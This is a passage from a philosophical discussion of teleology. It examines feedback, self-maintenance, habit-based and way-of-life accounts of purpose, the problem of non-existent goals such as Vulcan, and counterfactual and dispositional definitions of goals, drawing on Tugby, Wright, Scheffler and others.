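This helps the feedback definition at its weakest point by giving a possible source for a reference value other than a dial. If you turn a thermostat up from 20°C to 30°C, it works as well as before. If your body's reference temperature rose from 37°C to 45°C and your body reached it, you would die and your body would stop regulating its temperature. A reference value can therefore be wrong for the body itself, whereas the thermostat's 30°C is wrong only for the people in the house.

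But correcting errors and maintaining oneself are different things, and there are cases of each without the other.

| Case | Corrects an error | Renews its own material | Success helps it to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat heating a house | yes | no | no |
| Torpedo chasing a ship | yes | no | no |
| Robotic mower returning to its charger | yes | no | yes |
| Candle flame melting its wax | no | yes | yes |
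| Sleeper breathing | yes | yes | yes |
| Hunger striker refusing food | yes | yes | no |

The flame keeps itself going because its heat melts the wax it burns next, but it has no error signal. Requiring feedback as well as self-maintenance would therefore exclude it. The mower meets most of this combined standard because it monitors its battery and would stop without a charge. But a flat battery doesn't destroy the mower, and its owner can recharge it a month later. It also never makes its own blades or wheels.

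The hunger striker is the most serious difficulty. He defends his goal against disturbance, so if someone puts sugar in his water, he stops drinking it. His purpose is as much his own as any purpose could be, yet pursuing it harms his body. So the standard for what he is trying to do can't simply be what keeps him alive.

It is also doubtful that we can infer a purpose from a condition for survival. "You will die if your temperature reaches 45°C" states such a condition. A bridge will fall if its main cable snaps, but it doesn't follow that the bridge is trying to stay up. Defenders of self-maintenance can fairly reply that the body constantly acts to keep itself alive, while the bridge does nothing about its cable. This difference shows that the body is the source of its own continuation, but they would need a further argument to show that continuing is its purpose.

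Barandiaran and Rama argue that purpose can come from more than bodily survival, because behaviour has a self-maintaining organisation of its own, made up of habits. Each time you act on a habit, you strengthen the nerves and muscles behind it, which makes the habit easier to repeat. You may also arrange your surroundings to suit it, as a smoker does by keeping an ashtray on the table. Her habit can grow stronger while it damages her lungs, so what is good for a habit can differ from what is good for the body.

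A single habit resembles a parasite more than a subject, Barandiaran and Rama say. They think that an identity, with standards of its own, appears only when many habits depend on one another. This is a promising way to deal with the hunger striker, whose fast may express commitments that hold much of his life together. They then set out three minimal requirements for teleological behaviour:

- The system starts an action in relation to a goal.
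- While acting, it compensates for disturbances or switches to another strategy.
- It ends the action in a meaningful way, by registering success and moving on, by persisting when it has not yet succeeded, or by giving up coherently.

This account keeps feedback, because feedback is what compensates for disturbances, and adds requirements about how the activity begins and ends. These requirements exclude the torpedo. Somebody else launches it, it has nothing to move on to after a hit, and if it loses the ship, it runs until its fuel is gone instead of giving up. They exclude a thermostat less clearly, because it lights the furnace when the room cools and shuts it off at the right temperature. The account excludes the thermostat mainly because it has no other activity to turn to, and so no web of habits.

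Barandiaran and Rama use the A-not-B error, a mistake that infants make, as their test case. An infant finds a toy several times at place A, then watches someone hide it at place B, but reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant meets their requirements, and that the error is a breakdown of coordination among its goals and patterns of movement.

The example is well chosen because no infant dies from looking for a toy in the wrong place, so the purpose is clearly more than a condition for survival. But it also makes it harder to hold that standards come from self-maintenance. Reaching for A strengthens the habit of reaching for A, so it isn't a mistake by the standard of maintaining that habit. It is a mistake because the infant wants the toy. Barandiaran and Rama can say that a habit that doesn't serve the infant's other aims fits badly into the whole web. That may well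 be true, but we recognise the bad fit because we already know what the infant wants.

### Nahas and the artefact model

Nahas thinks a long line of theories went wrong by starting from artefacts. On what he calls the artefact model, we understand living things by treating them as if someone had designed them. He quotes the philosopher Michael Ruse, who in 1981 called this model "the key to biological teleology". Nahas treats "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" as a paradigm case because the paper relies on an analogy between organisms and machines with negative feedback.

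Nahas extends the criticism to Mayr, who announced in 1974 that biologists had solved the problem of teleology. In Mayr's view, natural selection produces a genetic program, and the developing organism follows it. Nahas replies that a goal has to originate in an agent, and that explaining behavior by feedback or a program does not identify the agent.

His main argument is that explaining people's goals by comparing people with knives is circular. A knife has the function of cutting because people have goals that cutting serves. This is convincing against anyone who thinks that every purpose comes from someone else's, because somebody must first have a purpose of their own.

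Nahas's objection is less damaging to Rosenblueth and Wiener. They didn't say that an organism's purposes resemble those that a designer gives to a machine, and their weapon has a goal that its designer never gave it. They applied one definition to machines and organisms alike. That definition may miss what matters about purpose, but it avoids the circularity that Nahas describes. The view that functions depend on goals, which Tugby attributes to Nagel, avoids it too. On that view, shivering has the function of warming you because it contributes to the goal of keeping your body at 37°C. Nagel and Nahas agree that goals should be explained before functions, but disagree about what it takes to have a goal.

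Nahas proposes that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life through many goal-directed activities that fit together over its life cycle. One of his examples of purposive design in nature is the leaf-tailed gecko, which looks so much like its surroundings that predators overlook it. The gecko hides by day, hunts at night and sometimes looks for a mate, and each activity makes sense in light of the others. A torpedo doesn't fit this definition of an agent, because it has only one activity, which isn't part of a way of life.

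This replaces feedback as the definition of purpose, although each of the gecko's activities may still depend on feedback. It also separates purpose from survival better than self-maintenance does. Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die. The journey is a poor way for each fish to keep itself alive, but it fits a salmon's way of life. A way of life doesn't have to involve feelings, so the account leaves open whether salmon feel anything.

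This approach loses precision. Nahas builds on the "ecological" account of agency, which treats agency as something we can observe, and he concedes that the account risks being unclear about when it applies. He contrasts it with the autonomy theory, which offers more detail on how purpose is physically realised and less on what goals explain. His own definition also contains the word "pursues", so someone who doubts that a machine pursues anything can't use the definition to find out. The robotic mower cuts grass, returns home when its battery is low, and may shelter from the rain, and these activities fit together quite well. Most people would still say that the mower has no way of life, but Nahas would need to explain whether that is because it does too little, because its owner gave it the routine, or because it isn't alive.

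## Goals that are absent, unreached or non-existent

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a small planet closer to the sun. Astronomers called it Vulcan and looked for it for about half a century, often during eclipses. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without it in 1915.

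The people who looked for the planet Vulcan had a purpose as clearly as Galle did when he looked for Neptune, and it was their own purpose, not a designer's or a user's. But the torpedoes and cats in the 1943 paper steer by signals from the ship or the mouse, and the problem of the missing goal-object is that Vulcan could send no signals because it didn't exist.

### The argument

Someone who looks for a thing that does not exist seems to fall outside the definition that Rosenblueth and colleagues gave:

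1. Behaviour is purposeful only if it aims at a correlation with another object or event, and only if signals from the goal direct it at some time.
2. Nothing can be correlated with an object that does not exist.
3. An object that does not exist sends no signals.
4. People sometimes look for objects that do not exist, and they do so on purpose.
5. So the definition leaves out some purposeful behaviour.

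Taylor took "correlation" to mean just a mutual relationship, but pointed out that it can also mean a constant relationship between kinds of things, such as mental states and brain processes. He thought the stricter meaning would make no difference to the 1943 argument, and it makes none to the Vulcan case either. Vulcan did not exist, so an astronomer could not be related to it, and no kind of event there could regularly accompany anything at the telescope.

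The premise about correlation is weaker than it looks, because the definition requires only that behaviour be directed to a condition in which the correlation holds, not that it hold already. A torpedo can be directed to a ship that is still a kilometre away, and an astronomer could be directed to the condition of having Vulcan in his telescope, even though that condition never comes about. But apart from somebody's interpretation, the 1943 paper's only explanation of "directed to" is that signals from the goal guide the behaviour, and signals have to come from something. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise about signals.

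Requiring signals from the goal gives strange results for the two planets Le Verrier predicted, Neptune and Vulcan. Neptune's gravity pulled Uranus off its expected course, and astronomers saw this in the light from Uranus, so a signal of a kind from Neptune did guide the search for it. Vulcan does not exist, so no signal from it could have guided anyone, and Mercury's odd orbit had another cause. By this standard, Galle was looking for a planet on purpose and the astronomers who looked for Vulcan were not, although they pointed similar telescopes at the sky for similar reasons.

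Rosenblueth and colleagues held that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Whether Vulcan, the supposed planet inside Mercury's orbit, exists makes no difference to an astronomer's nerves and muscles. So although a stubborn defender of their definition could say that the astronomers who searched for Vulcan only seemed to have a purpose, Rosenblueth and colleagues can't easily say this.

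### From lost keys to impossible constructions

Some missing goals are much harder to deal with than others.

| What is missing | Example | Does the object exist? | Can the goal-state come about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object out of sight | Looking for mislaid car keys | yes | yes |
| A state in the future | Jogging to become healthier | no separate object involved | yes |
| A goal never reached | A cerebellar patient trying to drink from a full glass | yes | yes, but it doesn't |
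| An object that does not exist | Looking for Vulcan | no | not in the world as it is |
| An object that could not exist | Looking for a way to square the circle with ruler and compass | no | never |

The definition can handle a search for lost keys fairly easily. Keys inside a coat pocket send no light to their owner, but the owner saw them yesterday, and the phrase "at some time" allows that signal to count. Animals can also act on earlier signals, even when the goal is no longer there. In the Morris water maze, a standard laboratory test, rats learn to find a platform hidden just below the surface of cloudy water. If the experimenter removes the platform, a trained rat swims back and forth over the place where it used to be.

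However, an object can exist without having sent any signals. Imagine a forger who draws a treasure map at random, and by coincidence there is a chest under the cross. The man who buys the map and starts digging is after something real, but the chest has had no effect on him. He is digging on purpose, just as he would be if the ground were empty. If purpose required signals from the goal, his digging would not be purposeful, even though the chest exists.

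Tugby recounts an example that Israel Scheffler gave in 1963. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing comes out. The cat can crouch in exactly the same way whether a mouse is hiding inside or there is no mouse, so nobody can tell which is true by watching the cat.

The cat is also harder to describe in terms of error than someone looking for keys, because it keeps still. It may correct its posture when it wobbles, but that error concerns its balance. Crouching for an hour doesn't bring it measurably closer to a mouse, and if there is no mouse, there is no distance to measure. An experimenter could observe control by error in the cat's pursuit of a mouse only after something came out of the hole.

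### Why a future goal needs no future cause

A healthier body next spring does not exist while somebody is jogging in November, so it can't send her signals now. Yet this is probably the easiest of the five cases. Aristotle had given health as the cause of walking about. Ernst von Glasersfeld argued, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, that such explanations run together two ideas. One is that a state in the distant future draws present events towards it, which he thought had no scientific use. The other involves only ordinary causes in their ordinary order:

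- The jogger has come to believe, from past experience, that jogging makes people healthier.
- She now calls this connection to mind, which von Glasersfeld called a "re-presentation" of it.
- That present thought makes her go out for a run.

All of this happens before her health changes. If a car hits her in the first kilometre, her health may never improve, but the explanation of why she set out is still as good. The belief doesn't have to be true, either. For centuries people with syphilis took mercury to get better, although it poisoned them.

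Von Glasersfeld's account has more trouble with things that nobody has experienced. He allowed that a prisoner planning to escape has some vision of life outside, made up of things the prisoner knows or dreams of. But he denied that Aristotle's highest good could guide anyone in this way, because nobody has experienced it or knows what steps lead to it. The same seems true of the Fountain of Youth, a legendary spring that makes old people young. The best answer is probably that people can combine things they have experienced separately, such as springs, medicines and being young. Von Glasersfeld also recognised a kind of goal-directed activity in which people try to establish causal connections they don't yet know, and an explorer looking for the Fountain is doing something of that sort.

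### Goals that nobody reaches

Rosenblueth and colleagues plainly didn't think a purpose has to be achieved, since their overshooting machine and their cerebellar patient both fail to achieve theirs. Tugby uses the machine to illustrate what he calls the problem of failure, which is that it is not obvious how a system that never reaches its goal differs from a system with no goal. He quotes the philosopher Lowell Nissen, who complained that theories based on observed success leave out "the large amount of behavior directed to goals never reached".

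In simple cases, control by error can distinguish a system that fails to reach its goal from one that has no such goal. For example, a shed might lose 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and contain a 1,000-watt heater with a thermostat set to 20°C. The heater can keep the shed at most 10 degrees warmer than outside, so if it is 5°C outside, the shed never gets above 15°C. The thermostat still registers a shortfall of 5 degrees, which keeps the heater on. A heater without a thermostat, left running, would also hold the shed at 15°C, but 20°C would play no part in its operation.

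The overshooting machine's feedback, like the cerebellar patient's, may no longer count as negative once the swings grow. A better test of whether the machine has a goal is whether the error drives the corrections. It did in the numerical loop with a gain of 2.2, so that loop had a goal, although it pursued it badly.

### What "looking for" does not imply

A non-existent goal is harder to reconcile with the feedback definition than a future one, because the definition describes purpose as a physical connection between two things, and looking for something apparently doesn't require that thing to exist. "She found the Fountain of Youth" implies that there is one, but "She is looking for the Fountain of Youth" doesn't. Most verbs that connect one thing with another are like "find" in this respect. You can't kick a ball or sit on a chair unless there is a ball or a chair.

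The philosopher Franz Brentano thought that this kind of directedness was the mark of the mind. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), he held that every mental act is directed upon an object, which need not exist outside the mind. When we desire, we desire something, and when we judge, we accept or reject something. He also held that nothing physical has this feature, which philosophers now call intentionality. If he was right, and looking for something is directed in his sense, then no arrangement of microphones and motors could look for anything. That would be the qualitative difference between organisms and machines that Rosenblueth and colleagues had not found.

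In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm turned Brentano's idea into logical tests for sentences. One concerns existence. A sentence passes if neither it nor its denial implies that there is, or that there isn't, anything to which a name or description in it applies. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes, since it leaves open whether there are any honest men. "Diogenes sat in his tub" fails, because it implies that there was a tub.

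Another test is substitution. If two descriptions apply to the same person, you can normally swap them without making a true sentence false. Chisholm's counterexample was that in 1944 many people knew that General Eisenhower was in command, but nobody knew that the man who would succeed Truman as president was in command, even though that man was Eisenhower. Substitution also fails with purposes. In the Greek legend, Oedipus set out to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not set out to marry his mother.

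The existence test does not reliably identify minds. "The stable is big enough for a unicorn" passes it and isn't about anybody's mind. Sentences about machines can pass it too. The American Mark 24 torpedo, which entered service in 1943, ran in a circle until its underwater microphones picked up a submarine. If there had been no submarine, it would have circled until its battery ran down, and it would still be natural to say that it was searching for one. So the problem of the missing goal-object arises even for the kind of machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues offered as their model of purpose.

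Chisholm's defenders could answer that we can describe this torpedo without the word "searching", by saying that its rudder stays at a fixed angle until the sound reaches a certain level. That is true, and it weakens the case for saying that the torpedo is directed upon anything absent. The substitution test separates the torpedo from Oedipus more clearly. If the submarine it is chasing is the oldest in the fleet, then it is chasing the oldest submarine in the fleet, and the same holds for any other true description of the submarine. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, but he would have called off the wedding if he had learned that she was his mother.

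### Quine's lions

The American philosopher W. V. Quine looked at how such sentences are built. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), he pointed out that "Ernest is hunting lions" can mean two different things, depending on where the words "there is" go:

- There is a lion that Ernest is hunting, or ∃x (x is a lion and Ernest is hunting x).
- Ernest is striving to bring it about that there is a lion that he finds, or Ernest strives that ∃x (x is a lion and Ernest finds x).

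If Ernest is tracking a lion that has escaped from a circus, "Ernest strives to find a lion" and "There is a lion that Ernest strives to find" are both true. If he is on safari and any lion would do, only the first is true. Quine compared this with hunting unicorns. "There is a unicorn that he is hunting" is the wrong way to describe a unicorn hunter, and only partly because unicorns don't exist. Lions do exist, and the same form of sentence is equally wrong for the sportsman on safari.

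The original objection also extends to cases where suitable objects are present. A man who steps out of a station and wants a taxi may have forty in front of him, with signals from all of them reaching his eyes. The 1943 definition requires a definite correlation with "another object", but he isn't trying to reach one with any particular taxi.

Quine's rewording also suggests a reply. It relates Ernest to the state of having found a lion, rather than to a lion.

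### Goals as states to be brought about

A defender of feedback can make the same change and say that a goal is always a state, and that an object is only part of the description of that state. The 1943 paper gives this view some support, since it calls a goal a "final condition" and its closing definition mentions only error, not signals.

If goals are states, a feedback loop needs only information about the current state and something that sets its reference value, as in Watt's governor. It needs nothing from the goal itself. A defender of the definition can therefore drop the requirement that signals come from the goal and keep the requirement that error controls the behavior.

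This deals fully with future and unreached goals. It also deals with lost keys, since their owner can feel whether they are in her hand. The man outside the station can try to be in a taxi without trying to be in any particular one.

The reply even covers some impossible goals. A technician could program the controller of a laboratory freezer to hold −300°C, although nothing can be colder than about −273°C. The controller would still subtract the setting from the measured temperature, so at −80°C it would calculate an error of 220 degrees and run the compressor at full power. The error would control the freezer even though it could never reach zero.

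But the freezer works like this only because its setting is on the same scale as its measurements. A search often has no such scale. If Vulcan existed, the angle between it and an astronomer's telescope would be a good measure of error. Since it doesn't, his only signal is "not found yet", which is the same on the thousandth night as on the first. That signal keeps the search going but doesn't indicate where to look next, whereas an error of 10 in the numerical loop produced a correction twice as large as an error of 5, in a definite direction.

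The amount left to search measures how complete a search is, not how near the searcher is to finding the object. If someone looking for her keys has searched four of ten drawers, six remain, and that number falls as she goes on. If the keys are in the car, the number still falls, and it reaches zero without her having found them.

A defender of the definition can accept "not found yet" as an error signal. Many household thermostats are almost as crude, since they only switch the heating on or off. But turning on the heating reliably warms the room, whereas opening another drawer may bring someone no closer to her keys. If this still counts as negative feedback, the term means something much weaker than control by the "margin of error", the 1943 paper's phrase. It seems better to say that searching, like a snake's strike, can be purposeful without much feedback.

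There must also be something that would count as finding the object. A search can meet this condition even if the object does not exist, because the seeker can apply a test that nothing passes. During the eclipse of 1878, two experienced American observers reported seeing Vulcan, and critics concluded that they had seen ordinary stars. Both sides knew roughly what would count as Vulcan, namely a body orbiting the sun inside Mercury's path. Likewise, someone looking for the Fountain of Youth can test a spring by giving its water to an old man and seeing whether he gets younger.

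Chisholm's substitution test is a more serious difficulty for the reply. For Oedipus, being married to Jocasta and being married to his mother were the same state, so if his goal was that state, he had the goal of being married to his mother. A defender can accept this in the sense in which Ernest is hunting a particular lion, since there was a woman whom Oedipus was trying to marry and she was his mother. But this leaves out what Oedipus thought he was doing, which is the purpose most people would ascribe to him. The defender could instead count states as different whenever their descriptions differ, but would then have to explain what makes one description Oedipus's own. The defender never has to explain this for a thermostat, whose goal is the same in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

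Impossible goals raise the same difficulty in another way. Squaring the circle means constructing, with only a ruler and compass, a square with the same area as a given circle. Thomas Hobbes published several attempts in the seventeenth century, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it is impossible. It is also impossible to divide every angle into three equal parts with those tools. If we identified a goal with the possible situations in which someone achieves it, these two goals would be identical, because neither has any such situations. But Hobbes was clearly trying to square the circle in his work, not to divide angles.

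Two freezers set to −300°C and −400°C also differ, although neither temperature is possible, because their controllers have different settings. Scheffler's cat has no such setting for us to read. The reply that goals are states allows the cat to have a goal when there is no mouse, but it doesn't explain why the cat is waiting for a mouse rather than a bowl of cream.

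## Fixing the goal by past success or by what would happen

Scheffler's cat, crouched at a mousehole, is waiting for a mouse even if the hole is empty. Perhaps it counts as waiting for a mouse because it has crouched at mouseholes before and sometimes a mouse came out. Or perhaps it counts because it would chase a mouse if one appeared. Both answers fix the goal by behaviour, past or possible, so neither has to mention an aim inside the cat.

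### Learning from past effects

Scheffler discussed learning from past effects in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958). An animal that learns this way repeats a kind of behaviour because of what that behaviour led to earlier. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open from inside, for example by pulling a loop of wire. At first a cat clawed and bit at everything until it caught the loop by accident, which could take minutes. After many trials it pulled the loop within seconds.

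The trained cat pulls the loop because doing so has let it out before, so we can explain the pull without mentioning the escape that follows. This explanation also works when the cat fails to get out. If Thorndike had jammed the latch, the trained cat would still have pulled the loop, and getting out would still have been its goal because of its past escapes.

But behaviour usually has several effects. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it, and asks whether the goal was milk, play or a cuddle. Earlier crying may have brought all three. If past effects fix the goal, the goal is whichever of these made the crying more frequent, and his parents could in principle find out by withholding one at a time. If all three contributed, the cry has three goals, which may well be correct.

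Past effects are much less help in fixing the goals of the machines in the 1943 paper. A torpedo that hits a ship blows itself up, so it can't learn from its success. Earlier torpedoes of the same model may have hit ships, and engineers may have kept the design for that reason. But then it was the engineers who learned, and the torpedo's goal depends on their purposes.

First attempts are also a problem for fixing the goal by past success. Thorndike's cat seems to be trying to get out of the box as plainly on its first day as it does a week later. Scheffler gave a similar example of a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door, though it may never have been in a cave before. You could reply that the dog has scratched at other doors, or that its ancestors scrabbled their way out of holes, which is plausible for dogs.

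The reply is weaker for people. When George Mallory set out for the top of Everest in 1924, nobody was known to have reached it. He had climbed many other mountains, which may explain why he wanted another summit. But those climbs would have prepared him equally well for a neighbouring mountain, so they can't have made Everest his goal.

Sometimes nobody ever succeeds, as when scientists search for an element that does not exist, a case Tugby mentions. Coronium is an example. In 1869 astronomers saw a green line in the light of the sun's corona that matched no known element. The search for coronium had a good precedent, because astronomers had detected helium in sunlight in much the same way and a chemist found it on Earth in 1895. But the green line comes from extremely hot iron. The success with helium can fix the searchers' goal as finding a new element, but not as finding coronium.

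### Wright's formula

Larry Wright stated a more general account in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). A system S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

- B tends to bring about G
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G

The second condition excludes Weiss's raindrops. Running downhill tends to bring rain to the ocean, but rain doesn't run downhill because this leads to the ocean. Perry had set nearly the same condition in 1917.

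Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, develops a definition similar to Wright's. The causation is "higher-order" because B's cause is itself a fact about causes, namely that B leads to G. Koons sees an advantage in not tying teleology to natural selection. Through learning, selection or design, something can happen because of what it leads to.

If "because" refers to history, the formula treats identical systems differently. Suppose a miller builds a float that opens the sluice gate of his pond. At another pond, a landslide has wedged a log against the gate, and the log opens it in exactly the same way. The miller's gate opens because opening it lowers the water, which is why he built the float. The log's effect played no part in how it got there. On this reading only the miller's pond has a goal, although no experiment on the two gates could reveal the difference. System-property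 theorists can't accept this, because they hold that only a system's present organisation and behaviour determine whether it has a goal.

The word can also refer to the present. A torpedo turns left because turning left tends to bring it to the ship, in the sense that it would have turned right if the ship had been on the right. This reading needs no past successes and suits first attempts much better. But it relies on a claim about what the torpedo would do instead of on the torpedo's history.

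Neither reading helps with impossible goals. Nothing that Hobbes drew tended to bring about a squared circle, so his drawing fails Wright's first condition. Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, made impossible goals one of his objections. He also denied that intentional human action fits the formula at all. Suppose someone in a lift presses a "close doors" button that an electrician disconnected years ago. She presses it in order to close the doors, but pressing it doesn't tend to close them. Wright could appeal to all the lift buttons that do work, or to her belief about this one. Her belief is the better explanation, but both repairs were meant to avoid relying on inner states of that kind.

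### If a mouse appeared

Braithwaite had defined plasticity by the different surrounding conditions under which behaviour ends in a given result. As Tugby relates, Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could stop requiring the result to come about. It would then be enough that the cat's present behaviour would lead to a mouse under conditions that might have held. Statements of this kind, about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, are called counterfactuals. Tugby puts the resulting definition roughly as follows:

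The cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that appeared from the hole, persisting as necessary.

Fixing the goal by what would happen deals with first attempts, since the dog would leave the cave if the door opened, even if it had never been in one before. It also allows the cat to have a goal at an empty hole. But the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if somebody put one beside it, so by the same reasoning its crouching is directed towards cream. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Cats will go after many things, so the number of goals has no obvious limit.

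Tugby points out that if goals consist in patterns of behaviour, and the cat's pattern fits the mouse and the cream equally well, nothing else about the cat can make one of them its goal. On this view, the problem is not just that we can't tell which goal the cat has.

The pattern may fit the mouse better than the cream, however. The cream example shows what the cat would do next, but not why it is crouching here. If you filled the hole with cement, a cat waiting for a mouse would probably try somewhere else, but if you locked up all the cream in the house instead, it would go on crouching. These counterfactuals are about the crouching itself, and they support the mouse as its goal. They might not distinguish mice from voles if both use the hole, but then "some small animal from this hole" may be a more accurate description of what the cat is after.

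The goal of a simple machine is often best described broadly. Tugby's example of failure is a homing missile that misses because its target releases decoys. If the missile steers only by heat, nothing about how it would steer in other circumstances shows that its goal is the aeroplane rather than a flare. Its goal is just to reach a source of heat, as with the missile that turned towards the baker's oven. Most people would resist describing the cat's goal so broadly, as merely food.

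### Goals and fragility

Tugby thinks that philosophers had already faced many of these problems with dispositions. A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, that a thing can have without ever displaying it. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks. The simplest definition is that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. This definition has the same form as the definition of the cat's goal, and both face difficulties. According to *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics*, philosophers still have no consensus on how to analyse dispositions.

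The simple definition fails when testing for a property removes it. The philosopher C. B. Martin (1994) imagined a live wire connected to a device that cuts the power at the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but current would not flow if a conductor touched it. In Tugby's version for goals, the cat's owner brings out salmon at the moment the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse and eats the salmon. So the cat would not catch a mouse if one appeared, even though it is waiting to catch one.

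Nissen had already raised similar cases against Nagel in 1981. One person really has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. Another is trying to lift a heavy weight but would quickly pull a muscle.

David Lewis (1997) repaired the definition of dispositions by requiring that the thing keep the internal property responsible for the disposition long enough to display it. Applied to the cat, the test would be what happens if a mouse appears and the cat keeps certain psychological and physical properties long enough to pounce. That excludes the salmon, because the salmon changes the cat. But the definition has to specify which properties the cat must keep. Specifying "wanting the mouse" would put the goal into its own definition. Describing the right nerve cells would avoid this, but it would require looking inside the cat, which the behaviouristic method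 was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even Lewis's condition doesn't help when the interference leaves the thing itself unchanged. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a runaway chain reaction, and it keeps that disposition even when boron rods absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction. Tugby's parallel case is a bird of prey that lives where its victims cast unusual shadows, which disorientate it and make it miss. The bird itself is unchanged and is still trying to catch its prey, but it would fail if prey appeared.

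The opposite error is to attribute a property to something that lacks it. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a noise when struck, and a man nearby who hates the noise tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Tugby pairs this with the philosopher Douglas Ehring's 1984 example of a bird that systematically misses and generally wounds its prey instead of killing it. Whenever prey appears, the bird behaves as if it were aiming to wound, though its goal is to kill.

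That last example is less convincing than the others, because Ehring simply stipulates the bird's real goal. If the bird comes back for the wounded animal, or stops attacking as soon as one dies, that is good evidence that it was trying to kill. If it flies off after every wounding and ignores the animal from then on, it is much less clear that Ehring's description is right. The example refutes a definition that rests on one counterfactual, but it is weaker against a definition that considers many together.

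### Excluding the obstacles

The natural response to the shadows and the salmon is to exclude them. Andrew Woodfield proposed a clause for this in 1976, in a book also called *Teleology*, although he was only considering what a follower of Braithwaite might do. The test is whether the behaviour would have reached its result if there had been no obstacles. He also counted the lack of something necessary as an obstacle, so the absence of a mouse is an obstacle to catching one.

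The clause gives the right answer about the bird if shadows count as obstacles, but it is hard to say what else does. A pane of glass, fog, a gunshot or a sudden cramp can keep a bird from its prey. The list may be endless, and if it is, a definition that depends on it cannot be completed.

If an obstacle is anything that prevents the result, then behaviour is directed towards a result whenever it would have led to that result had nothing prevented it. This is true of every behaviour and every result. Gravity and the lack of a rocket would count as obstacles to the crouching cat reaching the Moon, so its crouching would be directed towards reaching the Moon. Tugby calls provisos of this form trivial because they are always true and so can't distinguish the cat's goal from any other result.

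Woodfield's clause doesn't rule out drinking cream as the cat's goal either. If the absence of a mouse is an obstacle to catching one, then the absence of a bowl of cream is presumably an obstacle to drinking cream. If both obstacles are removed, the cat again counts as having both goals.

Defining obstacles instead as departures from normal conditions doesn't work in Tugby's example, because the prey casts those shadows regularly, so they are normal where this bird lives. If "normal" means the conditions in which the bird learned to hunt, or in which its ancestors evolved, the counterfactual depends on past success again. Combining the two repairs may be the best option for cats and birds, which have long histories of catching things, but it doesn't help with Mallory.

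Another proposal, from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2008), is that a thing has a disposition if it would display that disposition in a suitable proportion of cases. This allows for some failures, so a cat could be after a mouse even though it would sometimes prefer salmon. But suppose that in 100 possible encounters Ehring's bird would kill 5 times, wound 85 times and miss 10 times. Any required proportion low enough to make killing its goal also makes wounding its goal, and a higher one leaves only wounding.

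### Goal-directedness as a real property

Tugby thinks definitions by counterfactuals have a poor enough record to justify trying the reverse order of explanation, though he doesn't claim to have proved that none could work. He proposes that being directed towards a goal is a real property of certain complex systems, and that the counterfactuals are true because of it. The cat would chase a mouse because its goal is to catch one. Similarly, many philosophers now hold that a glass would break if struck because it is fragile, and that fragility is a real "power" of the glass.

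A power is directed towards its display even if the display never happens. A sugar lump that never gets wet, for example, is still soluble. A system that never reaches its goal likewise has a power that goes undisplayed. Tugby suggests that goal-directed powers are the plastic and persistent ones, meaning that a system can exercise them from many starting points and despite obstacles. They may depend on simpler powers of the system's parts without being reducible to them.

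Philosophers disagree about what this directedness is. Some compare it with the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist, and others treat it as a relation between properties. Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, takes being directed at an end as basic and uses it to define dispositions. But he intends this notion to be broader than goals and purposes, so a glass in a cupboard is directed at breaking when struck. Distinguishing the cat from the glass therefore also requires plasticity and persistence, which come in degrees. Tugby acknowledges that if the threshold is low, most or even all powers might count as goal-directed.

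If the property explains the counterfactuals and is not made up of them, two birds could in principle behave alike in every possible situation while one aimed to kill and the other to wound. No experiment could tell them apart, which is a serious problem for anyone who wanted an operational definition. Bridgman rejected absolute time because no measurement could reveal it, and he would presumably have rejected this difference for the same reason.

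This kind of explanation also risks explaining nothing. In a play by Molière, a student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means the power to put people to sleep. "The cat would chase a mouse because it has a mouse-directed power" sounds similar. It gives some information, since it implies that the cause lies in the cat and not, say, in someone pulling it along, but a biologist would want to know much more.

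Tugby also admits that it isn't clear whether a theory of powers can handle the hardest cases, which are impossible goals. If a power is always a power to do something possible, then Hobbes had no power to square the circle, yet he was certainly trying to.

### Counterfactuals as evidence

A milder reply keeps the counterfactuals but stops treating them as a definition. Tugby himself allows that they might be symptoms of the property. A chemist can use litmus paper to find acids without defining an acid as whatever turns litmus red. If bleach has ruined the paper, she concludes that the test went wrong, not that the liquid isn't acidic.

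The counterexamples are much weaker objections if we treat them as evidence. Suppose you release a mouse in front of the cat twenty times, and three of those times you also put down salmon. If the cat chases the mouse seventeen times and eats the salmon three times, you have learned that it hunts mice and likes salmon better. The three salmon trials are counterexamples to the simple definition, but as evidence they are just more information about the cat. You could also remove the shadows to see whether the bird's aim improves, and you wouldn't have to list every possible obstacle first.

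Powers's experiments already work this way. He found out which of four cursors a person was controlling by disturbing all of them and covering each in turn, and no single result had to be conclusive. The feedback test can still provide evidence in the same way. If error controls a torpedo's course under many different disturbances, that is strong evidence of what the torpedo is seeking, even if seeking something is not the same as passing the test.

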